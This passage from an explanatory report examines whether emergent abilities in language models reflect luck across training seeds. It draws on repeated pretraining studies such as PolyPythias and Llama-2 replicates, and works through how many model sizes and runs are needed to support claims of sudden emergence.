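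Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer networks on this puzzle, with 10 to 100,000 neurons in the hidden layer and 100 to 1,000,000 training examples. They ran 50 trials for every combination and counted a trial as a success if the network had an error of at most 10% on new examples within 100,000 updates. They did about 200,000 runs of ten seconds each, enough to measure the success probability directly. It rose with width in every setting they tried, apart from small dips within the margin of error. For some numbers of examples, it went from 0% in narrow networks to 100% in wide ones.

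Their explanation is that a wide network searches in parallel. Each neuron starts with random weights, and a few happen to emphasize the right switches from the start. These neurons need far fewer examples to learn the rest. A wider network has more neurons, so it is more likely to include some like these.

A small calculation shows what this does to a scaling curve. Suppose there are 50 switches, 3 of which work, and each neuron starts out connected to 2 switches at random. There are 1,225 possible pairs, and 3 of them consist only of working switches, so a neuron is lucky with a probability of q = 3/1,225, or about 0.24%. The probability that a network with r neurons has at least one lucky neuron is

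1 − (1 − q)^r

which gives 2% for 10 neurons, 22% for 100, 52% for 300 and 91% for 1,000. Going from 10% to 90% takes a 21.9-fold increase in the number of neurons, or 1.34 decades, and this hardly depends on q as long as q is small. By coincidence of the algebra, it is exactly the transition width that the power law for exact-match accuracy gives with an exponent of 1.

So the success probability can rise over more than a tenfold increase in size while every single-run curve consists of zeros and successes. The rise is narrower if a network needs several lucky neurons. If it needs four, the success probability climbs from 10% to 90% over a 3.8-fold increase in size, or 0.58 decades. One of Edelman and colleagues' proofs requires several lucky neurons as well as suitable settings, so the one-neuron calculation is only the simplest case.

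They also prove a limit on luck. Rearranged, their theorem says that for some choice of working switches, the probability of learning anything at all is at most

2rT / (τ²M)

where r is now the number of parameters, T is the number of updates, τ is the error in each update and M is the number of possible sets of k switches. More examples make the updates more accurate, and 1/τ² grows roughly in proportion to their number. The ceiling on the success probability therefore rises in proportion to model size, training time and data, and a shortage of one can be made up with another. The theorem assumes the worst possible errors in the updates, and a ceiling doesn't guarantee that the actual probability rises with it. The experiments are what show that it does.

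The best direct evidence for the lottery comes from a smaller test. Edelman and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden neurons, kept the five that ended up with the largest weights, reset them to their initial weights and retrained them on their own. These five neurons learned quickly, even when the seed for the rest of training changed, while most sets of five with fresh random weights did not. In this test, the luck came from the initial weights of a few neurons, not the order of the data.

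### Where the lottery account falls short

Chance might play a similar role in how transformers' attention heads learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* suggests that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so having more heads makes success more likely. The paper tested small transformers on two artificial tasks, a version of the parity puzzle and the prediction of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to simple rules about their neighbours. On both, more heads consistently led to a lower final loss.

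The study also tested whether finding the right cells is the hard part. With rows of 512 cells, the models had learned nothing after 10,000 training steps, but when the researchers nudged the heads towards the right cells, the models learned almost at once. Adding heads gives a model more chances to find those cells, but if the total width is fixed, it also makes each head smaller. Splitting a width of 128 into 128 heads still worked on the parity task but slowed learning on the cellular automata, probably because each head was too small to store the necessary information.

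Zhao's own results only partly fit the account. In the early workshop paper *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) found that depth affected the probability of success, while width mainly improved the average score of the successful runs. A lottery among neurons or heads would instead predict that width matters most for success. The counting task is a clearer exception, since widening the models made success less likely before it made it more likely. A wider network may have more chances to learn the general rule but also more chances to learn a shortcut that works only for short sequences.

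Another exception appears in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), which trained transformers of four widths. The models with a width of 128 did best on average. At widths of 192 and 256, one of the three runs at each width was still at the floor after 40,000 steps. Three runs per width are too few to estimate a probability, but they show that a wider network can still get stuck. One seed at width 256 escaped in the original run but stayed stuck in a separate, longer run, so the outcome depended on more than the seed.

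Parallel search is a well-supported explanation for why wider networks succeed more often on sparse parity, where almost all the difficulty lies in finding the right inputs. It is a plausible partial explanation for other tasks. Edelman and colleagues call sparse parity a toy problem, though a provably hard one. They also found that wider networks did better on most of 16 ordinary datasets from areas such as finance and health care, but that result concerns average error, not the share of runs that succeed.

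### Two experiments with language

Most language model tasks lack the exact rules of counting and addition. To study more realistic abilities without hundreds of full training runs, Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training it on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style multiple-choice questions. The main experiments used 80 of these partial reinitialisations, up from 20 in an earlier version, and also covered the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family.

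In the earlier version, most of the 20 runs with the smaller model scored close to 0% on MMLU when questions made up 5% of the training mixture. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one scoring 25% or more and the other still close to zero because its models did not answer with one of the available options. At more than 20%, every run scored better than guessing. With the larger model, every run did so at 10%. The clusters were also visible in the loss.

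The larger model's transition came at much smaller shares of questions, and the evidence about it is mixed. The earlier version described a gradual improvement without clear clusters, but a later version reported two clusters in accuracy and several in loss. Both used 20 runs per mixture, which is few for determining the number of clusters.

The runs show how reliably a damaged model relearns a way of answering, not how reliably a new model acquires an ability, and more runs would not fix this weakness. Qwen2.5-0.5B already scored 39.5% on MMLU before the researchers replaced some of its layers, and nearly all of the network, with most of its knowledge, stayed the same in every run. Results from fresh pretraining could vary more, because every layer would start from different weights, or less, because a slow run would have far more text and time to catch up.

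The clusters don't match the published MMLU jump very well either. That jump starts from the level of guessing, while the split in the Qwen experiment lies mostly below it, between models that don't give a valid option and models that do. The comparison between sizes is also uneven, because the smaller model went through its training data twice and the larger one five times. The researchers chose these numbers so that both would finish improving, but some of the larger model's reliability may come from the longer training.

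The other language experiment used 80 seeds and tested whether models could turn English statements into questions. A model can learn to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct, or to move the first auxiliary verb. The two rules give the same result for many sentences, and the training questions included only sentences of that kind. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct question begins with "Does" but a model that moves the first auxiliary will begin with "Doesn't".

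Runs again differed in what they learned, even with the same data, and the seed could determine which rule a model adopted. This is more informative than the split between high and low scores, which is largely a product of the test, since a model that sticks to the correct rule scores close to 100% and one that sticks to the other rule scores close to 0%. The researchers also changed the mixture of plain statements that the models had to copy, because statements with a clause in the middle encourage the correct rule.

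This also suggests that repeated runs are most likely to form two clusters on a test of one rule that a model either learns or doesn't. On a test that adds up many separate skills, the runs will tend to form a single cluster, even if learning each skill is a matter of luck. For example, if a model has an even chance of learning each of 57 subjects, independently of the others, the share it learns will usually be within about seven percentage points of one half. Two clusters can still appear on such a test if every question depends on one shared skill, as they did when Qwen had to relearn the answer format.

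GPT-3's two-digit addition scores included several intermediate values, which would hardly ever occur if every training run scored close to 0% or close to 100%. The models must therefore have differed in how well they had learned to add, not only in whether they had, although luck could still have moved their scores up or down.

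## Repeated pretraining of ordinary language models

The counting and addition experiments used models built for a single task, and the Qwen experiment retrained only a small part of a finished model. Neither shows whether ordinary pretraining, which starts from random weights and uses a large mixture of text, also produces some runs with an ability and others without it. Several groups have repeated ordinary pretraining often enough to check. Overall benchmark scores mostly change little from seed to seed, but when some of the same models were tested on single skills, there were clear successes and failures. Calculations below without a named source are original to this report.

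### Fifty Pythia runs

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. It added nine runs at each size to the existing one, for a total of fifty. All the runs used the same English text and lasted 143,000 training steps. Runs of the same size differed in their random seed, which set both the initial weights and the order of the text.

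Accuracy on standard tests rose with model size and varied little between seeds at each model size. But on four of the eight tests, every model did about as well as guessing, so those tests couldn't reveal a split between runs.

On the other four, the researchers flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. They flagged only two, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. Both had loss spikes (sudden increases in loss during training), and their weight statistics began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell.

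These two runs failed because training became unstable, not because the models missed one particular skill. Such failures could still distort a scaling curve. If the only 410-million-parameter model in a family came from one of these runs, it would look weak for its size, and the rise to the next larger model would look too steep.

The two-deviation rule can find one or two stray runs but not an even split. If five runs scored 30% and five scored 50%, each would be one standard deviation from the mean, so the rule would flag none. The paper's plots provide better evidence against an even split. They show the range that covers the middle half of the runs, which would be wide if the runs were evenly split, and van der Wal and colleagues describe accuracy as generally consistent across seeds.

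Models with similar scores did not always give the same answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Between seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where the models choose each option equally often, this means they give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. If both models score 50%, each could correctly answer up to 19% of the questions that the other gets wrong, measured as a share of the whole test.

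Some of these disagreements may come from questions where a model gives its top answers nearly equal probability, so a tiny change in probability changes its answer. A kappa of 0.5 is therefore consistent with the runs having learned different things but doesn't prove that they did.

### One skill at a time

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues used the same fifty runs to study individual skills. In the main task, the model had to repeat a pattern. For example, the prompt gives a sequence that ends in 9, then repeats it up to the 8, and the model has to supply the 9. Other tasks were to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two named people a sentence refers to.

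They tested each task with a single prompt and counted a run as successful if the model's most likely output at the end of training was the correct token. For each successful run, they searched the saved checkpoints for the first one that gave the right answer.

Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the pattern, while others of the same size did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it. The step at which they learned it varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

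The change within a run was abrupt even when Baherwani and colleagues measured the probability of the correct token instead of whether the model ranked it first. The probability stayed very small, then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a run that learns the task at step 50,000 changes within about 2% of its training so far. The gaps between checkpoints therefore can't explain much of the abruptness in runs that learn late.

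These results support the finding of Zhao and colleagues that success can depend on the seed and becomes more likely with size. They also suggest that some of the failed runs may just have been late. Suppose, as a simplification, that a run has the same small chance of learning the skill at every step. If the average wait is m steps, the share of runs that succeed within 143,000 steps is

1 − exp(−143,000/m)

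If the average wait before a model learns a skill halves from one model size to the next, going from 200,000 steps to 100,000, 50,000 and 25,000, then 51%, 76%, 94% and 99.7% of runs learn it by the end of training. The largest models would appear to learn the skill reliably and the smallest would appear to lack it about half the time, although every model could learn it eventually. A run that hasn't learned the skill by the end of training therefore doesn't show that the model is too small to learn it.

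A single prompt is also a narrow test. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the repetition task, the same run learned to answer them at different times. All ten 410-million-parameter runs succeeded on the original prompt. For one analysis, the researchers kept only the runs that could repeat the pattern in every prompt, and their results list seven, so the other three apparently failed on at least one prompt. One of the seven is seed 4, a loss-spike run, so a run with poor overall scores can still have this skill.

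### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

To find out what changed when a model learned a skill, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one just before it. Both checkpoints have the same attention heads, and each head's attention pattern sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's pattern. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Everything else, including the information that the head passed along, still came from the earlier checkpoint.

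After testing every head separately, they selected the 16 with the largest effects and replaced all their attention patterns together. They left out heads that were only learning to attend more to the first token, which is common and hard to interpret. Replacing the patterns recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the earlier model could give the right answer once its heads attended to the right positions.

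The model needed two attention heads for the repetition task, one that attended to the previous token and another that found the earlier copy of the sequence.

Choosing the heads by their effect makes some improvement likely, but it doesn't guarantee that attention patterns alone will close most of the gap. The result is therefore good evidence about the final step in learning the skill. It is weaker evidence about the rest of training, because the two checkpoints are usually only 1,000 steps apart and the earlier one may already have learned everything else the skill requires. The test also doesn't show why the patterns appear at step 20,000 with one seed and never appear with another.

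The attention heads explain why prompts for the same task can behave alike in some ways and differently in others. In the seven runs that could answer every prompt, the sets of 16 heads for two prompts shared six heads on average, nearly five times as many as expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy all at once, but learn when to copy at different times for different prompts.

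### Why overall scores hide these splits

The two studies of Pythia are compatible because a training run's luck with separate skills largely averages out on a broad benchmark. Even the score on a test of one skill will rise gradually during training if it averages over many prompts that become solvable at different times. Baherwani and colleagues link their results to an earlier theory that language models' smooth improvement is the sum of many small, abrupt changes.

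Abrupt changes can still show up in an average over many test items. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested whether Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured how well a model's internal representations matched human judgements of how related the two meanings were. The score changed markedly around training steps 1,000 and 2,000, probably because all the pairs depend on the same basic ability to use the neighbouring word.

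The same skill improved gradually with model size. The models' representations explained 15% of the variation in human judgements at 14 million parameters, 52% at 410 million and 60% at 6.9 billion. An ability can therefore appear abruptly during training but improve gradually with size.

Some irregular changes during training also appear in every run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a test in which models choose between two names, and found a period when accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The study repeated the test on nine variants of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Three differed in overall seed, three in the order of training text, and three in initial weights. The dip appeared in all nine, but its depth varied. Accuracy fell to 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another, so a single run would not have shown the dip's typical size.

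### Ten models with 7 billion parameters

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 architecture. They used the same 210 billion tokens in the same order for each model and varied only the initial weights. The table shows the standard deviation of the models' final scores in percentage points. For comparison, the last column gives the standard deviation expected if each answer were independently correct with a probability equal to the average score.

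| Test | Questions | Average score | Actual spread | Spread if every question were a gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |

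The last column shows that a stable average reveals little. Even if chance decided each HellaSwag question separately, most runs would score within half a point of each other. The actual spread is only about a quarter of that, which suggests that most questions had the same outcome in most runs. The small spread also rules out two widely separated clusters, because if the ten runs formed two equal groups, a standard deviation of 0.12 would put the groups only about a quarter of a point apart.

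On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the models scored close to the floor, solving on average only about 54 of the 1,319 problems. The spread in scores between runs was almost the same as pure chance would produce, as one would expect if different runs solved largely different problems. With only ten runs, each estimate of the spread could easily be off by a quarter, so this only hints that luck matters more near the floor, where claims of emergence depend on reliable scores from the smaller models.

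The MMLU results help explain a well-known jump. In the standard format, the model sees four options and must give the letter of the correct one. All ten models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the failure was probably not due to an unlucky seed. In the cloze format, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each option. The same models then averaged 37.5%, so they had some of the knowledge but could not yet use it to choose a letter.

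Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. After about 800 billion tokens, its score in the standard format jumped, and so did the probability it gave to the correct answer. From then on, it did better in the standard format than in the cloze format. So the change was real and fairly sudden, and did not come from the scoring method alone.

The comparison can't show that the change required 13 billion parameters, because training of the smaller models stopped after 210 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored about ten points above guessing on MMLU, so a model of that size can learn the format, though Llama's training data was different. The timing of the 13-billion-parameter model's jump could also be partly luck, since there was only one run at that size.

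### Repeated runs at larger sizes

Newer studies have repeated pretraining at several model sizes from 1 billion parameters up, usually to check a result about training methods. Most of their benchmark scores vary little between runs.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3 billion parameters. In contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly between eight runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Much of the variation remained when only the initial weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag were relatively stable, as they were in the 7-billion-parameter models, so the choice of benchmark may explain some of the disagreement between these studies.

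Instability also occurs at these sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for nearly every comparison at 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion parameters. At 1.3 billion, one of the three runs with one training method failed to converge. The paper notes that pretraining comparisons at this scale rarely include independent repeats.

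Repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute, so developers may want to estimate seed variance from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the variation between seeds closely followed the fluctuation in scores across the last few checkpoints of one run, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

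This shortcut works for ordinary noise in benchmark scores, but it could miss cases where some seeds learn a skill and others don't. A run's last checkpoints would all score near zero if the run never learned the skill, and near the ceiling if it learned the skill early. Either run would look stable, even though another seed could give the opposite result.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three seeds for its main 7-billion-parameter designs on web text. The largest model pretrained more than once in the published work examined here has 9.7 billion parameters and is in the Delphi suite. According to *Meta Models* (2026), Delphi has three runs at 10²¹ FLOPs, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The model from the single 10²³ run has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens.

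The 9.7-billion-parameter models used about 3% as much training compute as the largest GPT-3 model. The models at the upper end of the best-known jumps have 13 to 540 billion parameters, so these studies can't show how much those models' scores would have changed with another seed.

Delphi's repeated runs could still be useful for studying emergence. Marin Community's description of one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, says that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The three runs at 10²¹ are therefore close to the point where accuracy starts to rise. Testing them on single skills could show whether accuracy rises earlier with some seeds than with others.

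Differences between seeds shrink slowly as models grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measured disagreement by how much the loss falls when several models' predictions are combined. For Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, a tenfold increase in size reduced this measure by about 27% to 37%. In Pythia, disagreement shrank more slowly on tokens that were harder to predict. In DataDecide, it was higher on specialised material such as chess games and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text.

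*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a similar unevenness. Models trained with different seeds agreed more on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more specific content. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, while smaller ones never did. These results concern next-token predictions, not abilities, but they suggest that a stable average loss is least informative about rare and difficult skills, especially in small models.

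### When small models are badly tuned

Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't test whether the training recipe suits the model. If the learning rate is badly wrong for a small model, all ten runs in a set of ten seeds may fail, which would look like strong evidence that the model is too small to learn the ability.

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning matters by training models with randomly chosen settings. The share of settings with a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

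Given these shares, the smaller model needs about four times as many attempts to have the same chance of finding a good setting. With four random settings, the chance is 28% at 4 million parameters and 73% at 134 million. With 16 settings, the chances rise to 73% and more than 99%.

Too small a search could even hide a scaling law, the smooth fall in loss as models grow. Lourie and colleagues could not see the law when they tried four settings per model size. With 16 settings it was still too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was clear but the estimate was imprecise, and with 256 the estimate was accurate. Other choices, such as how to count parameters, mattered much less.

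Tuning can affect loss far more than the seed does. In the 300-million-parameter models from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats per token between seeds, or about 0.003 bits per character if a token is about four characters long. The margin that Lourie and colleagues allowed for a good setting is more than thirty times as large. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and data, but it shows why repeating runs with a poor setting cannot replace finding a better one.

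Poor tuning could create a false threshold for an ability. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when their loss is the same, and their own models followed this pattern on several simple tests. If an ability appears only below a certain loss, a badly tuned small model could lack it even though a well-tuned model of the same size would have it. This is an inference, because Lourie and colleagues measured loss and did not test whether tuning moves the point at which an ability appears.

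Suppose an ability requires a loss below 1.05 bits per character, and well-tuned models of four increasing sizes reach 1.10, 1.00, 0.92 and 0.85. The ability then appears at the second size. If poor tuning adds 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to these losses, the models reach 1.20, 1.06, 0.95 and 0.86, and the ability appears only at the third size. The loss also falls faster with size than it would with good tuning, because poor tuning adds less to the loss of larger models. The rise in performance could then look later and steeper.

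Using one training length for every size can also put small models at a disadvantage. In the Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps at every size except 410 million parameters, with the largest drops in the smallest models. They connect this to earlier research on small models whose internal representations are too narrow for the large vocabulary they must predict. Testing only the finished models would show a wider gap between small and large models than existed earlier in training.

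The tuning results are most relevant to claims based on very small models. Lourie and colleagues studied models with 4 to 268 million parameters and found that larger models were less sensitive to their settings. Poor tuning is therefore a less likely explanation for GPT-3's rise between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Ruling it out would require tuning each model separately, because a setting that suits one could be worse for the other.

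## How many sizes and runs an emergence claim needs

The four claims behind an emergence plot need different evidence. Testing whether small models lack an ability mainly requires enough training runs of the small model. Testing whether the ability rises steeply, or whether its trend breaks, requires enough model sizes. Testing whether the ability was unpredictable requires an attempt to predict it. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

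### Absence takes repeated runs

Two sizes can show that an ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, but each size needs several runs. Suppose researchers train three small models and three large ones, and all the small ones fail a task while all the large ones succeed. If size made no difference, any three of the six runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and only one puts every success at the larger size, so chance alone would produce this result 1 time in 20. With four runs at each size, it would happen 1 time in 70, and with one run at each size, half the time.

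If three runs of a small model all fail and three runs of a larger one all succeed, that is fair evidence that the larger model succeeds more often, but poor evidence that the smaller one can't learn the task. If each run of the smaller model succeeds with probability p, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if p were 63%, three runs would all fail 5% of the time. The table shows how many runs it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when successes are rare.

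| Share of runs that succeed | Runs needed to see one success | Runs needed to see two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 25% | 11 | 18 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Equivalently, if 29 runs in a row fail, a success probability above 10% can be ruled out with 95% confidence. The last column matters because one success among 29 runs is an outlier, and at least two are needed to suggest a cluster. The same numbers apply to rare failures among large models.

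Estimating a success probability takes more runs than showing that it is above zero. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 0.16, and five successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.81. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 runs.

These calculations assume that researchers chose the task, the sizes and the pass mark before seeing the results. Suppose instead that they search 200 tasks, and that half of all runs learn each task regardless of model size. With three runs at each of two sizes, there is a 1 in 64 chance that all three smaller models fail a given task and all three larger ones pass, so about three of the 200 tasks will look like clean cases of emergence. A simple safeguard is to use the first runs to choose a task and count only new runs as evidence.

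The claim should also name a model size. Wei mentions the linguist Tal Linzen's suggestion that the definition of emergence should specify a number of parameters, since nearly every ability is absent from a small enough model. A useful claim would be that fewer than 10% of training runs of a 13-billion-parameter model learn a task, given a stated recipe and amount of text. Researchers could test that with 29 runs, though they would also have to tune the recipe for that size.

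### Separating test noise from seed variance

Scores differ between runs partly because the models differ and partly because a test is a limited sample of questions. If each run answers m randomly chosen questions and the average score is p, the variance of the scores is approximately

s² + p(1 − p)/m

where s is the standard deviation that the seeds alone would cause. With an average of 50% and 100 questions, the second term gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If ten runs have an observed standard deviation of 7 points, the seeds account for about √(49 − 25), or 4.9 points. Using 2,000 questions would reduce the observed spread to about 5 points, but no number of questions could reduce it below 4.9.

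More questions therefore reduce test noise, but measuring s, the standard deviation between seeds, takes more runs. A single run on a million questions gives a precise score for that run and no information about s. With ten runs on 32 questions each, the test noise is nearly 9 points per run when the average score is 50%, which can hide moderate differences between seeds. Ten runs also estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, so subtracting the test noise works badly unless that noise is already small.

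On an ordinary benchmark, every run gets the same questions. The formula overstates the noise in comparisons between runs, because a hard question tends to be hard for all of them. But adding runs can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. For arithmetic and other tasks where a program can generate the questions, researchers can avoid this problem by drawing new ones for each run.

When a model scores near chance, an ability that seems absent may just be too small to detect with the number of questions on the test. On a four-option test, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard error of 4.3 points on 100 questions. A two-point advantage over guessing would be too small to detect with that many questions. The test would need nearly 1,900 questions for two points to equal two standard errors.

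### Steepness takes several sizes inside the rise

By the earlier spacing argument, neighbouring sizes must be no more than w/k apart on the logarithmic axis to guarantee that k sizes fall inside a rise of width w. Researchers need a larger k to measure the width more precisely. If k evenly spaced sizes fall inside the rise, its width is between k − 1 and k + 1 spacings. Two sizes inside the rise therefore determine its width to within a factor of three, three sizes to within a factor of two, and five to within a factor of 1.5.

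If an ability rises over about a 3.2-fold increase in model size, fitting three sizes inside the rise requires each model to be at most about 1.5 times as large as the one before. Filling the gap between GPT-3's 13- and 175-billion-parameter models at that spacing would take six additional sizes. If the rise took only a twofold increase, each model could be at most about 1.26 times as large as the one before, and filling the gap would take 11 additional sizes instead of six.

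Researchers also need at least one model size on the flat stretch at each end of the curve to locate the floor and ceiling. If scores are still rising at the largest size, researchers can determine only the minimum width of the rise.

With three sizes inside the rise, neighbouring scores typically differ by about 20 points. A standard error of 5 points on each score gives a standard error of 7 on the difference, which is tolerable. But if runs split into a group near 0% and a group near 90%, one run per size has a standard deviation of up to 45 points, and the apparent width of the rise depends on luck. Researchers claiming emergence then have to specify which curve is steep, because the success probability, the average score of successful runs and the average over all runs can each have a different width. One run per size is too few to measure any of these widths well.

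### Splitting the gap

An evenly spaced grid uses much of its compute on sizes where scores barely change. Researchers can use less by starting with widely spaced sizes, finding the gap with the largest rise in score, and training a model in the middle of it. On a logarithmic axis, the middle is the geometric mean of the two ends. For the gap between GPT-3's two largest models, with 13 and 175 billion parameters, that is √(13 × 175), or about 48 billion.

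The 48-billion-parameter model's score determines which size to try next. If the score is near the floor, the rise happens at larger sizes, and the next size is √(48 × 175), or about 91 billion. If it's near the ceiling, the rise happens at smaller sizes, and the next size is √(13 × 48), or about 25 billion. If it's in between, the rise extends in both directions, and researchers who want to measure its width need both sizes.

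The table gives the training compute for each run, estimated as 6 times parameters times tokens. The third column assumes that every model trains on 300 billion tokens, as the GPT-3 models did. The fourth assumes that tokens grow in proportion to parameters, reaching 300 billion for the largest model. The last column shows the accuracy predicted by the smooth curve fitted earlier to GPT-3's three-digit addition results.

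| Parameters | Compute at 300 billion tokens (FLOPs) | Share of the largest run's cost | Share if tokens grow with size | Accuracy on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 7% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 25 billion | 4.5 × 10²² | 14% | 2% | 26% |
| 48 billion | 8.6 × 10²² | 27% | 7% | 48% |
| 91 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 52% | 27% | 67% |
| 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 100% | 100% | 80% |

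Training one extra model, at about a quarter of the cost of the largest, would have tested whether accuracy on three-digit addition rises gradually with model size. Training all three new sizes would cost slightly less than a second 175-billion-parameter run, or only 37% as much as that run if the amount of training data grew with model size.

For very small models, the estimate depends on what counts as a parameter, because the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers make up a large share of the network. Lourie and colleagues keep the formula exact by counting the output table and the work done by attention but not the input table, which needs no multiplication. They fitted scaling laws with six ways of counting, and all six gave reasonable results, so this choice is unlikely to create or remove a jump.

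A claim of discontinuity can only be answered with a bound on the range of sizes over which the ability rises, and splitting provides one. Each split halves the gap on the logarithmic axis, so two sizes that start 13.5-fold apart are 3.7-fold apart after one split, 1.9-fold after two and 1.08-fold after five. After seven, they would differ by 2%, which is roughly what one extra layer adds. Researchers could then report that the whole rise takes less than a 2% increase in size, but not that it is discontinuous. With sizes this close, a small change in the network's shape or learning rate might also affect the result more than the difference in size.

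The method has a serious weakness if researchers train only one model per size. Suppose every run either fails or succeeds completely, and the probability of success rises slowly and steadily across the whole gap. After each split, one end of the remaining gap has a failure and the other a success, so the search can always continue. After five splits, the failure and the success are at sizes only 8% apart, although the probability of success differs by about three percentage points between them. This looks like a very sharp threshold, but a second search with new seeds would probably find one at a different size.

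The remedy is to repeat the runs at the two final sizes. If success is about equally likely at both, four new failures at the lower size and four new successes at the upper one would occur by chance at most about 1 time in 256. A mix of successes and failures at each size would show that the search's result had depended on chance in single runs.

### Where to spend the repeated runs

Because small runs take little compute, researchers needn't repeat both sizes equally often. Three runs at 13 billion parameters and three at 175 billion, all on 300 billion tokens, take as much compute as 3.2 of the largest runs. Five small runs and two large ones take as much as 2.4. If all five small runs fail and both large ones succeed, the probability that both successes would fall on the large runs by chance is 1 in 21. This is slightly stronger evidence than three small failures and three large successes,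 for which the probability is 1 in 20.

At the extreme, a developer can train the large model only once. If that run succeeds and 19 small runs fail, chance alone would put the one success at the larger size 1 time in 20. The 20 runs together again use about as much compute as 2.4 large runs. This design gives little information about how reliably the large model learns the task, but it is a much better test of whether the small model lacks the ability, since 19 failures limit the small model's success probability to about 15%, compared with 45% for five failures. The small runs may also need extra tuning, which would take more compute.

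A similar choice is whether to train a few sizes many times or many sizes once. Suppose 40 runs cover a hundredfold range of sizes, and the success probability follows a logistic curve that rises from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in the middle of the range. One design uses ten seeds at each of four evenly spaced sizes, and the other uses one seed at each of 40 sizes. Logistic regression can estimate how the success probability changes with size in both designs.

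For this gradual rise, the designs perform about equally well. Using four sizes locates the point where half the runs succeed to within a factor of about 1.34 (one standard error), and using 40 sizes locates it to within about 1.28. Both designs estimate the width of the rise to within roughly 30%. These standard errors are rough because they come from a large-sample approximation.

If the success probability rises over only a twofold range of model sizes, 40 sizes are much better than four sizes with ten runs each. About six of the 40 fall inside the rise, so its middle can be located to within a factor of 1.14. The four sizes are 4.6-fold apart, so more than half the time none of them falls inside the rise. The ten runs at each size would then show only that the change happened somewhere between two neighboring sizes.

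The regression requires the runs to be independent. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that models of different sizes get unrelated initial weights even when they share a seed. But a shared seed may also repeat the order of the training text, which could affect every size similarly. Giving each size its own seed avoids this problem and takes no extra compute.

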